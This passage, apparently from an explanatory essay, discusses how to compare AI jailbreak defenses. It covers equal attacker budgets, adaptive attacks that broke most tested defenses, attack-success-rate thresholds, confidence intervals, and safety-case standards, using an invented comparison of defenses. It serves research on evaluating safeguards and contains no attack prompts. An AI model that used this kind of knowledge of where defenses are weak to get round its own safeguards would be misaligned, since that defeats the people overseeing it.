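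The objection is correct about difficulty and skill. Equal budgets only ensure that attackers used the same measured resources, and a defense that takes an unusual idea to break may survive for years before anyone has that idea. The protocol therefore does not combine API access and open weights in a single ranking.

Within one level of access, researchers can test whether unequal effort could explain a result. In the invented comparison, C has an ASR of 10% through the API and B has 20%. The researchers could give attackers ten times the budget against C without changing the budget against B. If C still has the lower ASR, a moderate difference in effort probably doesn't explain its lead. If the order reverses, the researchers should report how much extra effort that took. If it took only a little, the two defenses are practically tied.

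A second team of attackers can help account for differences in skill. The researchers could also have each defense's developers attack the other defense, since they have a strong reason to find its weaknesses. Either way, the report should record the hours, queries and computing used on each defense, including for failed attempts, so that later teams can see which defenses received little attention.

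If no one compares defenses in a controlled test, a developer still has to choose among them, and will probably rely on evaluations by the people who built them, where effort is far less equal.

### Whether a required level is better than a ranking

The other objection is that developers should ask whether a system is safe enough, not which method is best. All the options in a ranking may be inadequate, as most of the twelve language-model defenses were under adaptive attack. UK AISI therefore starts its process with a requirement, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

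This objection is right for a decision about release. Suppose the developer in the invented comparison requires an ASR of at most 5%. With open weights, data filtering would rank first, but its ASR of 45% is nine times the limit. The developer should therefore keep the weights private or find a better defense.

Setting a requirement does not remove the need for controlled tests, because a static attack or a judge that misses many harmful answers could make almost any system pass. A system can also pass by chance. Through the API, A + C meets the 5% limit exactly and the full system scores 4%, but with 300 goals both confidence intervals extend above 5%, so neither test shows that the true rate is below the limit.

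Someone also has to choose the level, and the choice may depend on a comparison with what other developers do. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents as a shared minimum for the industry, consists entirely of defenses that other developers already use. This makes it a practical way to improve the weakest systems, because no company can say the defenses are impossible to implement. But a standard based on what leading companies currently do doesn't show how much protection a dangerous model needs.

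Developers can use both approaches in order, first rejecting every system that fails the requirement for its planned access, then comparing the cost and over-refusal of those that pass. For example, if both A + C and B + C met the limit for a hosted model, the developer could choose the cheaper one. If only one passed, the developer would not need to compare them.
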